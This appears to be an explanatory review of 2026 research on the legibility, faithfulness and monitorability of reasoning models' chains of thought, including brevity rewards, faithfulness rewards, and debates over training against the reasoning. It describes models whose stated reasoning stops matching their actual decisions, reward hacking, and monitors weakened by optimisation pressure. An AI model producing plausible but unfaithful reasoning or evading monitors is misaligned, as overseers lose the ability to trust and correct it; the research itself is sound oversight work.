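Researchers still disagree about what readable reasoning is. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, note that earlier definitions range from whether a person can follow the text to whether a weak verifier can reject bad answers. They propose a measure called transfer utility, in which a small model receives the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and tries to finish the problem. The score is the small model's average accuracy as the share of the reasoning it sees grows from 2% to 100%.

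One study used about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models, most of them released in 2025, on mathematics, science and logic. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, and repeated itself least, but ranked 11th for transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first for transfer utility but 11th for avoiding repetition and 10th for brevity. More accurate models tended to have slightly lower transfer utility (a correlation of −0.39), and no model ranked in the top three on all five of the study's measures.

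These results make it harder to design a reward. A short text may skip steps that only a strong model can fill in, while a thorough one may be too long to read. A penalty on length would favour GPT-OSS-120B over Kimi-K2-Thinking, and a reward for transfer utility would do the opposite. Transfer utility helped predict how well weak models could verify reasoning in mathematics and logic, but it helped less with reasoning that relied on facts. The study used only models as readers, so it does not establish which texts people would find clearest.

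Emmons and colleagues deliberately use a human reader as their standard. A monitoring program might be able to use text that people can't follow, so their scores are a lower limit on how much oversight the text allows, and a fall in them is an early warning.

### Readable text and faithful text

Readable text is not necessarily faithful. Nobody can observe the whole computation behind an answer, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked whether reading a model's reasoning on one question helps to predict its answer to a similar one. Other models made the predictions, first without the reasoning and then with it. If a is the proportion of correct predictions, the score is:

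(a_with − a_without) / (1 − a_without)

For example, if the reasoning raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. This measure resembles the prediction tests that researchers have given to people who study game-playing agents.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues used the score to study rewards for brevity, which developers add to save computation. They trained three open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in three ways. One method cuts off every answer at a fixed length, which is a hard constraint. Another puts a target length in the prompt and penalises any departure from it. The last compares answers to the same question, and gives a correct answer a bonus proportional to:

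0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

The shortest answer in the group gets 0.5 if it is correct, and the longest gets −0.5. Incorrect answers get no bonus for being short, but can be penalised for being long.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. With a target length, one model's reasoning became about 70% shorter and its score fell from 38% to 21%. But the last method made another model's reasoning 65% shorter while its score rose from 30% to 33%, so brevity alone does not explain the losses. Most of the loss came from models that had become less consistent, giving different answers when asked the same question again, which no explanation can make predictable. Across the 15 settings, the change in faithfulness correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46).

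One case shows that clear reasoning can mislead. Before training with a target length, a model that used patients' records predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others. Its reasoning accurately identified glucose as the deciding factor. After the training, it predicted diabetes for about half of the patients in the prediabetic range and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, although its predictions no longer followed glucose reliably. The reasoning would have seemed as sensible to a reader as before, but its faithfulness score on this task had dropped from 77% to 12%.

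Even before the training, the models' reasoning was least helpful in the most important cases, those where a small change to the question changed a model's answer. In these cases, predictors who had read the reasoning did 2 to 3 percentage points worse than those who had not.

Training affected monitorability less. In this study, monitorability meant whether a monitor that read only the chain of thought could tell that an addition to the question had changed the answer. In medical questions, the addition might be a sentence claiming that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong option. The trained models acknowledged such influences about as often as before, except when training had greatly shortened their reasoning. This is plausible because acknowledging an influence takes only a sentence, whereas fully explaining a diagnosis may take pages.

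Anwar, Bakker and colleagues show in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that text can carry information about the output and still be hard to monitor, because a monitor may fail to extract that information. The same problem arises with the robot that signals its destination by the length of a pause, since an observer may fail to interpret the pause.

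### Rewards for faithfulness

Some researchers now reward faithfulness directly, though they define it differently. In *GRACE* (2026), a step is faithful if the documents given to the model support it. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on task success alone improved its task performance but lowered its faithfulness score from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both, and the pattern held for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Supported steps make it easier to check an answer against its sources, but the model may still have reached the answer some other way.

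*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) applies the idea to models that control robots. It trains a critic to judge whether five connections within each reasoning trace are consistent, and uses those judgments as a reward. The hospital robot would need something similar, since a nurse wants its stated reason for a detour to match the detour. Consistency is weaker than faithfulness, because a model can learn to write reasons that suit whatever it was already going to do.

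*Drop the Act* (2026) is more closely tied to the model's internal computation. It targets what it calls theatre, in which a model keeps writing reasoning after it has settled on an answer. A probe, which is a small program that reads the model's internal activity, estimates when the model has committed to an answer, and training uses that estimate to filter the rewards. Theatre fell by 11% to 100% across four types of task. The method addresses when the model decides, and its developers treat whether the stated reasons support the answer as a separate question. It also relies on the probe staying accurate as the model changes. The researchers kept the probe fixed during training and checked the results with independent judges.

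### Whether to train on the chain of thought

The argument for leaving the chain of thought alone is that it is useful evidence. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that OpenAI already reads it to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading the reasoning worked better than watching actions alone, and that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports a widespread worry that changes in training could undermine this monitorability. According to *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, adding a chain-of-thought monitor to the reward can help under light optimisation pressure, but stronger pressure can make the chain of thought less informative.

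OpenAI therefore recommended against strong direct pressure on the reasoning of frontier models. The blogger thezvi is stricter in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, arguing that developers should train only on the final output and never on whatever they use to detect misbehaviour. A check is more trustworthy if the model has had no incentive to pass it.

Companies have followed this rule only partly, and have sometimes broken it by accident. When DeepSeek trained R1, it scored helpfulness on the final summary alone, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but it scored harmlessness on both the summary and the reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The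 same error had affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time.

Supporters of a legibility reward can reply that training for correct answers alone also changes the text. It produced R1-Zero's mixed languages and OpenAI's unintelligible mathematics, and in DeepSeek's small model the language mixing got worse as training continued. Reasoning that nobody can read is poor evidence, even if its developer has put little pressure on it. Developers also have a commercial reason to shorten reasoning, so without a reward for clarity, many models would be rewarded for brevity instead, even though *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor.

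It is not yet clear whether reinforcement learning harms monitorability. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier findings as inconsistent, and monitorability mostly survived in the brevity experiments.

A reward that counts English words gives the same score whether or not a model admits that a colleague's opinion swayed it, so it creates no direct incentive to leave the admission out. A reward for reasoning that looks harmless does depend on what the model admits, which is what an overseer wants to know. Rewarding the form of the text is therefore easier to justify than rewarding its content, but the brevity rewards also concerned only form and still made most of the models less faithful. Rewards on the text also cannot score reasoning that a model never writes down. A developer who adds even a simple language reward should test faithfulness and monitorability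 before and after, using tests that play no part in training.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the choice by letting one model reason freely and having a second turn its reasoning into an explanation for people. The first model would face no pressure to write clearly, which might also reduce the legibility tax. However, the explanation would be post hoc, with the same weakness as the output of Lipton's second model, and overseers would still need the original reasoning to check it against. Outsiders often can't see that reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues, for example, had to leave out GPT-5, Claude and Gemini because their developers provide only summaries of it.
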